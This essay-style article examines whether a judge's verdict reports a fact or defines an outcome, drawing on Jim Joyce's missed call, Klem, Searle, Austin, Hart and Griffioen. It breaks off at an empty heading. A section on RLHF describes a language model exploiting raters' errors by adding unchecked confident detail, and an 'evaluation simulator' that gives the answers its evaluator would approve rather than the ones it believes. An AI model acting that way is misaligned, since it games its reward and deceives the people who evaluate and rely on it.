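# Constitutive and evidential verdicts: when a judge's ruling defines the outcome

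## What it means for a verdict to define or to estimate an outcome

A verdict is a ruling, score, rating or label that a judge gives on a particular case. The judge may be an umpire, a court, a human rater or an automated scorer. Philosophers of language, law and sport disagree about whether a verdict reports something that was already so or makes it so. The disagreement also matters to engineers who train AI language models on large collections of human verdicts, because what a model learns from them depends partly on whether they report outcomes or define them.

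One baseball game helps separate the parts of the question. A pitcher throws a perfect game when no opposing batter reaches base by any means, which normally takes 27 outs in a row. On 2 June 2010, Armando Galarraga of the Detroit Tigers retired the first 26 Cleveland batters (Moody, *June 2, 2010*). The 27th, Jason Donald, hit a ground ball to first baseman Miguel Cabrera, who threw to Galarraga, covering first base. If the ball got there before Donald, he was out and the game was over. Umpire Jim Joyce called him safe, but video replay clearly showed that the throw had beaten him. Galarraga got the next batter out and finished with a 3–0 win and one hit against him. "I just cost that kid a perfect game," Joyce said in the umpires' locker room.

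After the call, "Donald was safe" was false as a claim that the runner had beaten the ball to first, but Joyce's ruling had made it true as a claim about where Donald was entitled to stand. Donald stayed on first, and he had moved up to third by the time the game ended. The play, in the words of NBC Connecticut, "went into the books as an infield hit". Claims about the perfect game have the same two senses, so HeraldNet's *Commissioner won’t reverse ump’s mistake* (2010) could report without contradiction that the baseball commissioner would not award Galarraga "the perfect game he pitched".

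### The terms

The underlying fact is what the verdict is about, where that holds independently of the verdict. Here it is the order in which the ball and the runner arrived. The verdict is Joyce's call. The official outcome is what people record and act on once the judge has ruled, in this case a runner on first base and a hit in the statistics. Griffioen (2015), in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, makes the same three-way distinction between the runner beating the ball to the bag, the umpire calling him safe, and the runner being safe, though she argues that the call is not a report at all.

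An evidential verdict estimates an underlying fact and can be wrong about it, while a constitutive verdict defines the outcome. Some verdicts are almost purely one or the other. If an appraiser values a painting for a curious owner who has no plans to sell, the valuation is only an estimate, more or less accurate, with no official effect. Appointing somebody chairman is almost purely constitutive. The philosopher John Searle calls such utterances declarations. If the speaker has the authority and performs the act successfully, the person becomes chairman, and there was no earlier fact of chairmanship for the speaker to get wrong.

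An umpire's call both estimates an outcome and defines it. Searle explains this in terms of "direction of fit". A statement is supposed to match the world, whereas a declaration changes the world to match the words. "You are out" has both directions. We can ask whether the fielder tagged the runner off base, but if the call survives any appeal, the runner is out "for baseball purposes" regardless of the facts. Searle thinks institutions need such rulings because arguments about facts could go on indefinitely, and they have to stop before the next step can follow, whether that is sending a prisoner to jail or retiring the side. He adds that an umpire or a jury can lie, whereas someone who declares war cannot lie in declaring it, which shows that the umpire's call still includes a factual claim.

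J. L. Austin had noticed the same dual role earlier, in *How To Do Things with Words*. His class of "verdictives" includes the findings of juries and umpires, and also estimates, grades, ratings and assessments, which need not be final. Austin held that an umpire who gives the batsman out makes the batsman out, but that the ruling "still purports to be correct or incorrect".

A ruling is evidential or constitutive only in relation to a particular fact or outcome. Joyce's call was evidential about the race to the base and constitutive of Donald's place on it.

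### Three tests

The oldest test is Plato's, and it concerns the order of explanation. In the *Euthyphro*, as Griffioen quotes it, Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question about a judge is whether something is so because the judge says so, or whether the judge says so because it is so. A ruling constitutes whatever is so because of that ruling. The answer differs for the two things at issue in Joyce's call. Donald had a right to the base because Joyce called him safe, but the ball beat him there and would have done so even without an umpire.

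One can also ask whether it makes sense to say that the judge was mistaken, and about what. Joyce was mistaken about the throw but not about whether Donald could stay on first, because his call settled that. For this test, "mistaken" has to mean that the ruling did not match some fact, since people also call rulings bad for other reasons. An umpire who takes a bribe and happens to call the play correctly has ruled badly but made no mistake about the runner.

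We can also ask what would change if someone with the authority overturned the ruling. In Galarraga's case, the hit would disappear from the statistics and the number of perfect games would rise by one, from the 24 that Sports Illustrated's *Baseball Gods Punish Marlins After They Pull Eury Perez From Perfect Game* counted in July 2026. Donald would still have arrived after the ball. Officials treated the matter in much the same way. The commissioner, Bud Selig, agreed in a statement reprinted by Mitchell (2010), in *Bud Selig*, that there was "no dispute" that the game should have ended differently. But he left the result alone because, Newsday (2010) reported, he feared setting a precedent for overruling judgment calls. The blogger Andy (2010) had predicted this in *The non-reversal of Jim Joyce’s call*, arguing that baseball had never overturned an umpire's judgment call in this way.

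Baseball has, however, changed an official outcome long after the event by changing a definition. On 23 June 1917 Babe Ruth walked the first batter, punched the umpire and left the game after four pitches. Ernie Shore replaced him, the runner on first was out trying to steal second, and Shore retired the next 26 men in order. For more than seventy years this counted as a perfect game. In 1991, according to Diario Libre's *Babe Ruth realizó cuatro pitcheos y fue expulsado del juego* (2026), a Major League Baseball committee adopted a stricter definition under which no opponent may reach base at all, and the game became a combined no-hitter. Nobody had re-examined the plays. The official outcome depended on both the umpires' calls and the rule for classifying a game from those calls, so a change to the rule was enough to change it.

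The tests are more useful on cases where the answer is less obvious.

A tennis line call works like Joyce's call. Suppose a serve lands a centimetre long and the official calls it good. The official is mistaken about where the ball bounced, but the serve counts because of the call. Reversing the call would change the score but not where the ball landed. The same is true when a camera system makes the final ruling, since its call counts even if it misjudges where the ball landed.

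The underlying fact is harder to identify for a gymnast's execution score. A judge can miss physical facts about the routine, such as a bent knee or a step on landing. But the score also depends on how much she deducts for each fault. Where the scoring standard fixes the deduction, she can get that wrong too. Where the standard leaves the deduction to her discretion, "mistaken" fits less well, and critics have to call it "harsh" or point out that she deducted less from the previous gymnast for the same fault. Reversal still distinguishes the two roles of the score, because a revised score can change who wins the medal but not whether the knee was bent. The score is constitutive of the ranking and evidential about the knee, but where the deduction is discretionary, it is unclear whether there was any fact for the judge to estimate.

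A credit rating is mainly evidential. It estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and a high rating does not make the borrower's finances sound. The agency can be mistaken, but a single default does not prove it, because bonds with a one-in-a-hundred chance of default do sometimes default. Showing that a grade was too generous takes many borrowers with the same grade. A downgrade may itself push a borrower towards default if lenders respond by charging more. The downgrade then influences the outcome without defining it, since the borrower's position would not have changed if lenders had ignored it. The same rating can be constitutive of something else. If a fund's mandate allows only bonds above a certain grade, the grade determines whether the fund may hold the bond, even if the agency has misjudged the borrower.

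A diner's rating of four stars out of five is the hardest of the cases, because nobody has said what the stars measure. They might report how much she enjoyed the food, which was settled before she rated it. She could then be wrong only by pressing the wrong star or by misremembering the evening a week later. The stars might instead be advice about whether other people will enjoy the food, in which case she could easily be wrong. Or someone may hold that a meal has no quality beyond what diners say of it, so there is no separate fact for the rating to get wrong. On any of these readings, the rating is constitutive of its own contribution to the restaurant's average. No test can settle which reading is right until someone specifies the underlying fact.

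### Exploiting the judge

Exploiting a judge means getting more favourable verdicts by taking advantage of the judge's errors instead of improving what is judged. Suppose the judges at a gymnastics meet all sit on one side of the floor. A gymnast with a bent left knee could raise her score by training until the knee is straight. If she instead got the same increase by turning her routine around so that the bent knee faced away from the judges, she would be exploiting them.

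A judge's error alone does not amount to exploitation. Joyce's call was badly wrong, but Donald had only run to first base. Exploitation also does not require intention. A gymnast who tries many routines and keeps the one that scores best may end up with one that turns her bad knee away from the judges, and never know why it scored best.

A judge can be wrong only about something that the verdict doesn't itself decide. A person who flatters his way into being appointed chairman really is chairman, so the appointment contains no mistake about who the chairman is. But if the appointment was supposed to go to the most capable candidate, it was also an estimate of capability, and flattery may have exploited an error in that estimate. People who disagree about whether somebody gamed a judge therefore often disagree first about what the verdict was meant to estimate.

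An independent check is a measurement of the underlying fact that does not depend on the judge whose verdicts are in question, such as the video replay of Joyce's call. A judge error model is an assumption about how often, and in which cases, the verdict differs from the fact. Two examples are "umpires miss one close play in fifty, as often in the runner's favour as against him" and "these judges never see a left knee".

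### How a verdict becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and chooses the better one, often on a graded scale. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale that allows ties and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, that does not. He illustrates the choice with two answers about the capital of France. One is just "Paris". The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and the rater in the example prefers it. Suppose the date is wrong and the rater did not look it up.

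Developers then pool the comparisons from many raters into a dataset. A verdict stored as training data is called a label. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" at this point, so the data no longer show whether a preference was strong or slight. In the Paris example, the longer answer is labeled "chosen".

The third step is to fit a reward model, a model trained on the labels to predict which outputs raters will approve. It assigns each response a score r, and the usual formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns scores into a probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

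P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of three to about 95. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score has no meaning apart from the comparisons behind it. Each score combines everything that swayed the raters, including honesty, tone and length.

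Fitting the reward model changes the verdict's role. The annotator's preference for the longer answer could be wrong, at least about the date. (It is disputed what raters' labels are supposed to estimate, if anything, and Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer.) During fitting, "chosen" is the correct answer by stipulation. A reward model that scored the longer answer lower because of its false date would count as less accurate on this example than one that reproduced the annotator's oversight. The longer answer is now better for training purposes, just as Searle's runner was out for baseball purposes.

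Finally, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The reward model scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Lambert calls a learned reward model a noisy proxy and warns that optimizing too hard against it amplifies any biases in the labels. If raters reward confident detail that they do not check, the language model can raise its score by adding more, true or not. This is exploitation of the judge in the sense above, and it requires no intention on the model's part. The extreme case is an evaluation simulator, a trained system that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct rather than the ones it believes. Alignment researchers call it a "human simulator" because they usually have a human evaluator in mind.

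## The view that the ruling makes the outcome

In a story told in baseball, three umpires discuss their work. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the third umpire's view, a pitch that has reached the catcher is neither a ball nor a strike until the umpire's ruling makes it one.

The line comes from Bill Klem, a major league umpire from 1905 to 1941, and there are two versions of how he came to say it. Tallarita (2026) writes in *Calling Balls and Strikes* that a batter let a pitch go by, Klem hesitated, and the batter asked whether it was a ball or a strike. "Sonny, it ain't nothing 'til I call it," Klem said. According to the Los Angeles Times' *On Close Calls* (1985), Klem gave much the same answer when asked what he did when he made a mistake. As a reply to the batter, the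 remark implies only that a pitch has no standing in the game until the umpire rules. As an answer about mistakes, it implies the much bolder claim that his rulings could never be wrong. That claim doesn't follow from the first, since a loan application also has no standing until the bank decides on it, and the bank can still decide badly.

The rulebook gives Klem some support. The 2025 edition, as Tallarita quotes it, defines a strike as "a legal pitch when so called by the umpire" that also meets one of seven conditions. For example, the batter may have swung and missed, or not swung when part of the ball passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate from below his kneecaps to the middle of his torso. Griffioen finds it unclear whether the call, the condition or some combination of the two makes the pitch a strike. Read literally, the definition requires both, so the call is necessary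 but cannot by itself turn a pitch outside the zone into a strike. The rulebook defines a ball without mentioning the umpire, as a pitch that misses the zone and that the batter does not swing at. Taken literally, the rules make a pitch down the middle that the umpire calls a ball neither a ball nor a strike.

Nobody notices this gap during a game, because other rules depend on what the umpire called. A batter takes first base once the umpire has called four balls. Rule 8.02(a), reproduced in Baseball Rules Academy's *8.02 Appeal of Umpire Decisions*, makes the umpire's judgment final on balls and strikes, fair and foul, safe and out. These rules support Klem's view better than the definition of a strike does.

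Since 2026, batters, pitchers and catchers have been able to appeal the umpire's call on a pitch to a tracking system, although each team starts the game with only two challenges. MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* describes these as challenges to calls that players feel the umpire "got wrong", which implies that a pitch is a ball or a strike whatever the umpire calls it. Yet the change also fits Klem's view. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from a website that grades umpires, treats the new system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is", because the system's zone can now overturn the umpire's call. By that reasoning, the final ruling determines what a strike is. The umpire still makes that ruling on the many pitches that nobody challenges, and his call changes the count even when the website marks it as an error.

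### Griffioen's restricted voluntarism

Klem offered no argument, but Griffioen does. She starts with a baseball version of the question in the *Euthyphro*, asking whether a runner is safe because the umpire calls him safe or is safe independently of the call. She names the two answers after positions in theology. Theological intellectualists think God commands what is right because God knows it to be right, while voluntarists think God makes something obligatory by commanding it. Similarly, an umpire intellectualist thinks the umpire recognises a fact about the runner, while an umpire voluntarist thinks the call creates that fact.

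Griffioen first criticizes a compromise that she attributes to the philosopher J. S. Russell, on which a call reports whether the runner was "really" safe and also settles whether he was "officially" safe. She argues that real safety cannot be a physical fact as opposed to an institutional one, because nobody is safe or out except within baseball. She also rejects the idea that "official" means only "as written in the scorebook", because a call permits the runner to stay on the base or obliges him to leave the field, and the rest of the game proceeds from there. She concludes that, for every purpose that matters in playing the game, whatever the umpire calls is the case.

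Suppose an umpire misses a third strike and the batter hits the next pitch for a home run. If the batter was really out, he had no right to be at the plate, and the run did not really count. The real score and number of outs were then different when the next batter came up, and the pitcher might have thrown to him differently if the call had been right. Within an inning or two, nobody can say what the real score is, because nobody played the game that would have followed the correct call. Some people try to keep the real record anyway. Griffioen mentions a German website, Wahre Tabelle ("true table"), that publishes corrected football standings.

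Griffioen also argues from the umpire's authority. If the rules alone oblige a runner who is out to leave the field, he has that obligation whatever the umpire calls, and the umpire merely tells him about it, rightly or wrongly. Jason Donald would then have been breaking the rules in Galarraga's game by standing on first base, where the umpire had told him to stand, which is hard to believe. She adds that on the intellectualist view a sensor could replace the umpire, which she expects baseball purists to find objectionable. This part of the argument is weaker, because the purists' dislike is not evidence about what a call is, and a sensor's ruling could create entitlements just as an umpire's does.

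In her view, a call is a kind of order. Being safe means being entitled to the base, and being out means being barred from it and obliged to leave the field. The call creates these entitlements and obligations. Like "shut the door", it is neither true nor false.

So far, nothing in this view prevents an umpire from ruling however he likes. Griffioen again borrows a solution from theology. Some philosophers of religion hold that God's commands create our obligations but respond to facts about goodness that they do not create, so God can have reasons for commanding one thing and not another. An umpire likewise creates the runner's right to the base while responding to things he did not create, including what happened on the field and whether the play was consistent with the rules. He can be wrong about either.

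Seeing the play correctly does not always settle the call. A runner who beats the ball may still be out for running outside the baseline or batting out of turn. If he stripped to his underwear on the way, the umpire might have to rule from his sense of how people ought to play the game. When the play is too close for anyone to tell whether the runner beat the ball, the umpire still has to rule, and he may reasonably give the runner the benefit of the doubt. Griffioen also expects certain virtues of an umpire: sincerity, impartiality, confidence, competence and consistency. An umpire's strike zone may differ a little from another's, but he should apply the same one throughout a game.

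These considerations bear on what an umpire should call, but a call that ignores them still counts. Griffioen considers an umpire who calls a strike on a pitch thrown behind the batter. She answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that he would have no good reason for the call, not that it would be void. Similarly, an insincere promise is defective but still binding. A call fails to take effect only when no umpire has really made one, for instance when a muscle spasm jerks the umpire's arm into the "out" signal or the man behind the plate is an impostor. She makes these claims only about Major League Baseball and leaves open whether they hold for other sports.

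### Power, convention and credit

The literary theorist Stanley Fish, who argues that readers make a text's meaning rather than decode it, also liked to quote Klem. According to Tallarita, Fish took the remark to show that umpiring, judging cases and interpreting literature are all matters of power, and that whoever holds the office determines what counts as true. Griffioen holds that a call can be authoritative and still be bad, because the umpire ignored reasons he had. If calling is only an exercise of power, it is hard to say what is wrong with a bad call, except that people without the power dislike it.

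This is the most extreme form of Fish's view, and Tallarita acknowledges choosing a pure version of the theory for clarity. Fish rejected the label of relativist and denied that interpreters can give an utterance any meaning they like, but he continued to deny that rules constrain interpretation.

Fish himself was milder still when he wrote about baseball for a newspaper. His article, *Professor Sokal's Bad Joke* (1996), defended sociologists of science against the physicist Alan Sokal, who had hoaxed one of their journals. Fish wrote that balls and strikes do not exist in nature. People constructed them, but they are still real, as the salaries of those who produce and prevent them show. The rule makers could vote tomorrow to give every batter four strikes, but they could not sensibly put the pitcher's mound 400 feet from the plate, because the game also depends on physical facts.

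The essay does not mention umpires, and its argument does not depend on them. People invented checkmate, but two players can reach it without an arbiter and without either of them noticing. An outcome may therefore exist only by convention and still occur without a judge's ruling. Someone who wants to show that an umpire's ruling makes a pitch a strike has to say what the ruling adds to the convention.

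In an essay carried by NHPR, the philosopher Alva Noë argues that a strike call is more about who deserves credit than about where the ball went. He takes the call to mean that the pitcher threw something the batter should have hit. Whether the batter should have hit it is a question within the game, and measuring the ball's path does not obviously answer it.

A pitch in the 1956 World Series tests this idea. Don Larsen of the New York Yankees had retired 26 Brooklyn batters in a row and had two strikes on the 27th, Dale Mitchell. Mitchell let the next pitch go by, and the umpire, Babe Pinelli, called strike three, which gave Larsen a perfect game. Mitchell always maintained that the pitch was outside the strike zone, and Tallarita cites a book on the game according to which nearly every Yankee with a good view agreed with him. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later argued that Pinelli was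 right even though the pitch was a few inches outside, because with so much at stake a batter had to swing at anything close.

The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman, in correspondence that Tallarita reports, objected that this confuses two senses of "ought". The batter was imprudent to let a close pitch go, since the umpire might call it a strike, but it does not follow that he had a duty to swing or that not swinging was a reason to call him out. Berman's objection seems right, and it counts against this particular defence of Pinelli. But Gould and Berman both knew the ruling was final and still argued about the reasons for it, which they could not have done if a ruling were only an exercise of power.

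### Courts, bets and concepts

The view has greater consequences when the judge is a court. Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State* describes the law against murder as an instruction to officials to apply coercion to anyone who commits murder. That wording makes the murder the condition of punishment. In his account of the courts, however, Kelsen argued that the condition is really a finding by a competent court, following the prescribed procedure, that the man committed murder. Until a court has made that finding, the killing does not exist as a legal fact, even if people know it happened. A prison governor must therefore hold a man convicted of a murder he did not commit, and may not hold a murderer whom the court acquitted.

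A homicide verdict is a strong example of a constitutive verdict, but it is only partly constitutive. The victim is alive or dead regardless of the trial, and the court cannot determine whether the defendant killed him by predicting its own ruling.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a case without this complication, a series of fair bets. It is an example of what he called pure procedural justice, because no independent standard determines who should end up with the money. If the players joined freely, the bets were fair and nobody cheated, the final distribution is fair, whatever it is. But the players must actually place the bets, and nobody may justify handing out the money in some pattern by saying that fair betting could have produced it. Rawls classed the criminal trial as imperfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard for the right result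 (the guilty should be convicted and nobody else) but no procedure that always achieves it.

Betting is about the clearest case of a procedure that makes its own correct outcome, but it supports Klem less than it seems to. Before a roulette spin, there is no fact about who should win. If the ball lands on red and the croupier pays the players who bet on black, the croupier has made a mistake, because the spin determined the winners and the croupier only had to read the result. For a judge like Klem, the last step of the procedure has to be the judge's own choice, with nothing for that choice to match. Three friends set up such a procedure when they agree to let a fourth pick the restaurant.

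The philosopher Crispin Wright asked a similar question about concepts in works including *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Many judgments merely track a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, which is settled without them. Wright proposed that other judgments, when people make them in good conditions, help determine it. Colour is the usual candidate. If people with normal eyesight look carefully at a tomato in daylight and judge it to be red, arguably nothing further could show that they are mistaken, because being red is partly a matter of being judged red in such conditions. Shape is different, because an object may look pear-shaped to a careful observer and turn out not to be when she walks round it or measures it.

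Wright attached four requirements to the proposal so that it would not be true of everything. First, we must describe good conditions for judging in substantial terms, since "whatever it takes to get the colour right" would make any judgment authoritative. Second, the description must not assume facts about which things fall under the concept. Third, we must be able to know, just by reflecting on the concept, that judgments made in those conditions are true. Fourth, there must be no better explanation of why the judgments and the truth agree.

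A call at first base does not meet these conditions. A well-placed umpire usually gets the call right, but the better explanation is that the ball and the runner arrived in a certain order and he saw it. A gymnastics judge's discretionary deduction is a more plausible candidate. If experienced judges with a clear view and no stake in the result all think that a landing deserves a deduction of three tenths, it is hard to say what besides their judgment could make three tenths correct. Even then, only judgments made in good conditions have this authority, so a judge who was tired, badly placed or bribed can still be wrong.

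### What a judge aims at

The main objection is that a judge who cannot err has nothing to get right. Jim Joyce watched first base to find out whether Donald was safe. If being safe just means being called safe, there was nothing to find out before the call. Russell complains that the view is too convenient for umpires, who could never make a bad call, and that it undermines the point of a contest, which is to measure the players' skill. Television had already made Klem's position harder to defend by 1985, when the Los Angeles Times remarked that viewers at home sometimes saw a play better than the officials did.

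The objection works against Klem's reply about mistakes but does not refute Griffioen, because a decision can have an aim without being a report. A committee that appoints a chairman states nothing true or false, yet it may spend weeks looking for the most capable candidate. Similarly, Joyce was trying to see whether the throw beat the runner, which his call could not alter. Griffioen allows that Joyce's apology may have been appropriate, but she places the fault in the assessment he acted on, not in the call. She answers the worry about contests by arguing that most calls rest on an assessment of the play, so they usually reflect the players' skill.

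This reply brings her close to her opponents. On an ordinary close play, she thinks the umpire tries to establish the same fact that they think he reports. Both sides agree that Joyce misjudged the throw and that Donald was then entitled to the base. They disagree about whether Joyce, in calling "safe", stated his mistaken judgment or only acted on it.

That disagreement makes little difference to whether somebody has exploited a judge. Whether an umpire's calls are reports or orders, a runner who learns to slide so that his body hides the fielder's tag is winning calls through the umpire's errors.

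## The view that the ruling reports a fact and can be wrong

At his 2005 confirmation hearing to become Chief Justice of the United States, John Roberts compared judges to baseball umpires, telling senators that "Umpires don't make the rules; they apply them." On this view, the law already contains the answer to a dispute, and the judge's job is to find and announce it. According to *Umpires as Legal Realists* (Blake, 2012), Roberts also agreed with a senator's suggestion that legal questions have right answers, much as a pitch is either a ball or a strike.

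Some readers think Roberts meant only that judges should be neutral between the parties, but Tallarita thinks he talked too much about applying rules for that to be all he meant. The image of the judge as a mouthpiece is far older than baseball. Cicero described a magistrate as a speaking law, the English judge Edward Coke called the judge the law speaking, and Montesquieu called judges the mouth that pronounces the law's words. William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) stated a similar idea as a doctrine, that court decisions are evidence of what the common law is. On this view, a later court that rejected an absurd precedent was declaring that the precedent had never been law, not changing the law.

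The reporter view explains why people complain about officials. As NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect* points out, if there are facts about a play that do not depend on the umpire, it is no surprise that umpires make bad calls and that people argue about them. But the view does not explain why anybody obeys a bad call. When a newspaper prints the wrong score, it runs a correction and the standings do not change. Joyce's report that Donald had beaten the throw was also wrong, but Donald's hit stayed in the records. Defenders of the reporter view have to explain how a false report can still decide the outcome.

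### Final but not infallible

The best-known explanation comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart was answering people who held that the law is simply what the courts say it is. Their case is strongest for a supreme court, because calling its decision wrong changes nobody's rights, and insisting that the court is final but not infallible can therefore seem pedantic. Bishop Hoadly had made the point more boldly in the eighteenth century, when he said that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver.

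Hart imagines a game in which the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and usually agree. To end disputes quickly, they then appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. The players' own counts no longer affect the result, and in one sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can. He may fail because he makes an honest mistake, is drunk, or does not care. If he records a run when the batsman has never moved, the run counts even though his ruling is wrong.

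In a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. People might enjoy playing it if he chose with some regularity, but he could not make a mistake about the score, because his choice alone would make it correct.

Someone who watched only the scorer might not be able to tell whether the players were playing the ordinary game or scorer's discretion. The difference lies in what the players are doing when they state the score. Suppose a player in the ordinary game says that her side has twelve runs, and the scorer writes down eleven. She has applied the same rule as he did and reached a different answer, and either of them may have made a mistake. In scorer's discretion, "we have twelve" could only be a prediction of what the scorer would write, and it would be wrong if he wrote eleven.

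An appeal to a higher official would correct some of the scorer's mistakes. But some appeal has to be final, and the official who hears it can also be mistaken, drunk or dishonest.

This account suggests a reply to one of Griffioen's arguments. She objected that if the rules alone determine who is out, then Donald was breaking the rules by standing on first base. But baseball has one rule about what puts a runner out and another that makes the umpire's application of it final. Donald was out because the ball beat him to the base, and he could stay there because of the finality rule. So an umpire can report a fact, get it wrong, and still change what the players may do. Whether "safe" means beating the throw or having the right to stay on the base remains open, but that is mostly a question about the word.

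People easily lose track of Hart's distinction because they use "discretion" for two different things. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner 2011) discusses an army example that Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin used to separate them. If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use his judgment, but he can choose the wrong men even if nobody reviews his choice. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five he likes, the sergeant has no standard to violate. Hart's ordinary scorer resembles the sergeant under the first order, if the sergeant's choice is final, whereas the scorer in a game of "scorer's discretion" resembles the sergeant under the second.

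Hart thought that judges sometimes choose an outcome rather than report one. Rules have a core of settled meaning, but they also have what he called an open texture, which leaves cases at the edges where an official has to choose. Courts have far more power to choose than scorers do, partly because their choices become precedents. Hart wrote that there may be "no answer—only answers" when a dispute reaches the most basic rules of a legal system.

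Dworkin argued that a theory like Hart's has to give judges the freedom of the sergeant who may pick anyone. Shiner thinks this charge fails because the army example depends on a superior who gives orders, while a court developing precedent often works from earlier decisions by courts at its own level. But he also thinks Hart invited the charge by writing so often of gaps and open areas in the law. If Hart is right that the law leaves some areas open, some rulings in those areas resemble the gymnastics judge's discretionary deduction, and there may be no prior answer for the judge to get wrong.

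### When mistakes become normal

A game can survive some plainly wrong rulings, but Hart conceded that there is a limit. If the scorer departs from the rule often enough, or repudiates it, the players may stop accepting his rulings. If they keep accepting them, they are playing "scorer's discretion" rather than cricket or baseball. A legal system could change in the same way if most judges disregarded even the clearest statutes and everyone accepted their rulings.

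Hart denied that this possibility shows anything about the courts as they are. People could also start breaking all their promises and eventually stop thinking it wrong, but that is no reason to think promises bind nobody now. He thought a rule binds judges at a given time only if they generally comply with it and most people treat departures as wrong, even when nobody can reverse the result.

Baseball's strike zone is a good test of the concession. The 2010 rulebook put the top of the zone at the middle of the batter's torso, but Blake reports that umpires almost never called a strike above the belt. They had begun to lower the top of the zone around the 1960s, and players, managers and the commissioner came to accept it. Despite these frequent and accepted departures from the written rule, baseball did not turn into scorer's discretion, because the umpires had replaced one rule with another.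 If an umpire called a ball on a thigh-high pitch down the middle, the pitcher could still complain that the call was wrong, because everyone knew roughly where the working zone ended.

Hart's concession therefore needs a third possibility, in which officials and players abandon the written rule but follow a new one that officials can also get wrong. Blake quotes the columnist George Will's quip that if the Supreme Court decides what the Constitution means, umpires decide what the strike zone is. That is plausible for umpires as a group over several decades, but it does not follow for one umpire and one pitch, because he works with a zone he did not choose. Anyone who accuses him of an error has to say which zone they mean, since an umpire who called a chest-high fastball a ball was wrong under the rulebook but right under the umpires' practice.

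### The finding and the order

J. L. Austin's classification of speech acts can describe a ruling that is both a report and a decision. His verdictives deliver a finding about fact or value, based on evidence or reasons. His exercitives are decisions that something is to be so, such as appointments, vetoes and commands. A judge may do both in one sentence, but Austin distinguished them. "It is yours" is a verdict, while "you shall have it" gives effect to the verdict. Assessing damages also differs from awarding them. If a judge overestimates the cost of repairing a car by £1,000, her assessment is wrong, but the defendant still owes the full amount awarded.

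Both sides can accept this separation. Griffioen accepts it and argues that the umpire's finding comes before the call, which is only an order. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, treats the finding and the decision as parts of the call.

He illustrates the difference between recording and directing with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the detective writes "bacon" and later realises that the man took pork chops, he can correct his list. The shopper cannot fix his mistake by changing his own list, because the list was supposed to guide what he bought and the mistake is in the shopping.

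Now suppose the shop charges the man for whatever is on the detective's list. If the detective writes "bacon" by mistake, the man has to pay for bacon, but the list is still wrong about what he took. Searle thought the rulings of judges and umpires are like this. He called them "representative declarations", and later "assertive declarations". They are claims of fact that an institution treats as decisions.

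### Russell's umpire as witness

J. S. Russell applied Austin's idea to umpires in *The Concept of a Call in Baseball* (1997). As Griffioen quotes him, an umpire is a witness, and his call reports something that has already happened. The report can be true or false. Russell agrees that the call also creates something, but only in the sense that the report stands as the official determination of what happened, and the game continues from there. The umpire's first job is still to report the event correctly, and Russell thinks an umpire should not call a play he did not see.

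Russell therefore needs the distinction between real and official safety that Griffioen rejects. His account, written long before hers, contains an answer. It refers to a state of affairs before the call, and he says we can ask whether the runner was out according to the events as they took place. The play and the force-out rule determine whether Donald was really out, while Joyce's call and the finality rule determine whether he was officially out. Both facts depend on baseball, but they have different grounds, so one can hold without the other.

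Griffioen also worried that soon after a missed call nobody can say what the real score is. That is a good reason not to keep an alternative scoreboard, but Russell does not need one. He can compare each call with the play and the official state of the game at that moment. After Joyce's mistake, the official state was two out with a runner on first, and the umpires could still be right or wrong about what the next batter did.

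The laws of cricket draw the same distinction explicitly. Lenta and Beck (2006) explain in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* that, under the 2000 code, an umpire must rule "Not out" if the fielding side does not appeal, even when the batsman is in fact out. The umpire has not made a mistake, and he may know that the batsman is out. The rule is meant to make the fielders ask for a ruling, much as a court waits for somebody to sue.

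Lenta and Beck also discuss a stranger case devised by Colin Radford. A batsman is out "caught" if a fielder catches the ball off his bat before it touches the ground. He is out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits his leg, without touching his bat first, when it would otherwise have hit the stumps. Radford imagines an umpire who sees the ball hit the batsman's leg in front of the stumps and carry to the wicketkeeper, who catches it. The umpire cannot tell whether the ball brushed the bat on the way. If it did, the batsman is out caught, and if it did not, he is out leg before wicket. But the umpire has to specify which, he is not certain of either, and any doubt must count in the batsman's favour. So it seems he must rule "Not out" even though he knows the batsman is out.

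The law that Lenta and Beck quote governs what the umpire must decide when doubt remains, so his doubt does not itself make the batsman not out. The ball either touched the bat or it did not, and the batsman had broken one law or the other before the umpire had any doubt. An official outcome can therefore differ from the facts even when the judge has seen everything he could and followed every rule.

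Russell is less convincing about corrupt calls. According to Griffioen, Russell holds that a biased or inattentive call is a call only in a "merely technical and equivocal sense". But when a bribed umpire calls a runner out, the runner still has to leave the field. Griffioen objects that on Russell's view people could dispute only whether the umpire had made a call, not whether the call was good. Hart's version avoids this problem because the drunk or wilful scorer in his example still makes rulings that are final but wrong.

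### Interpreting the strike zone

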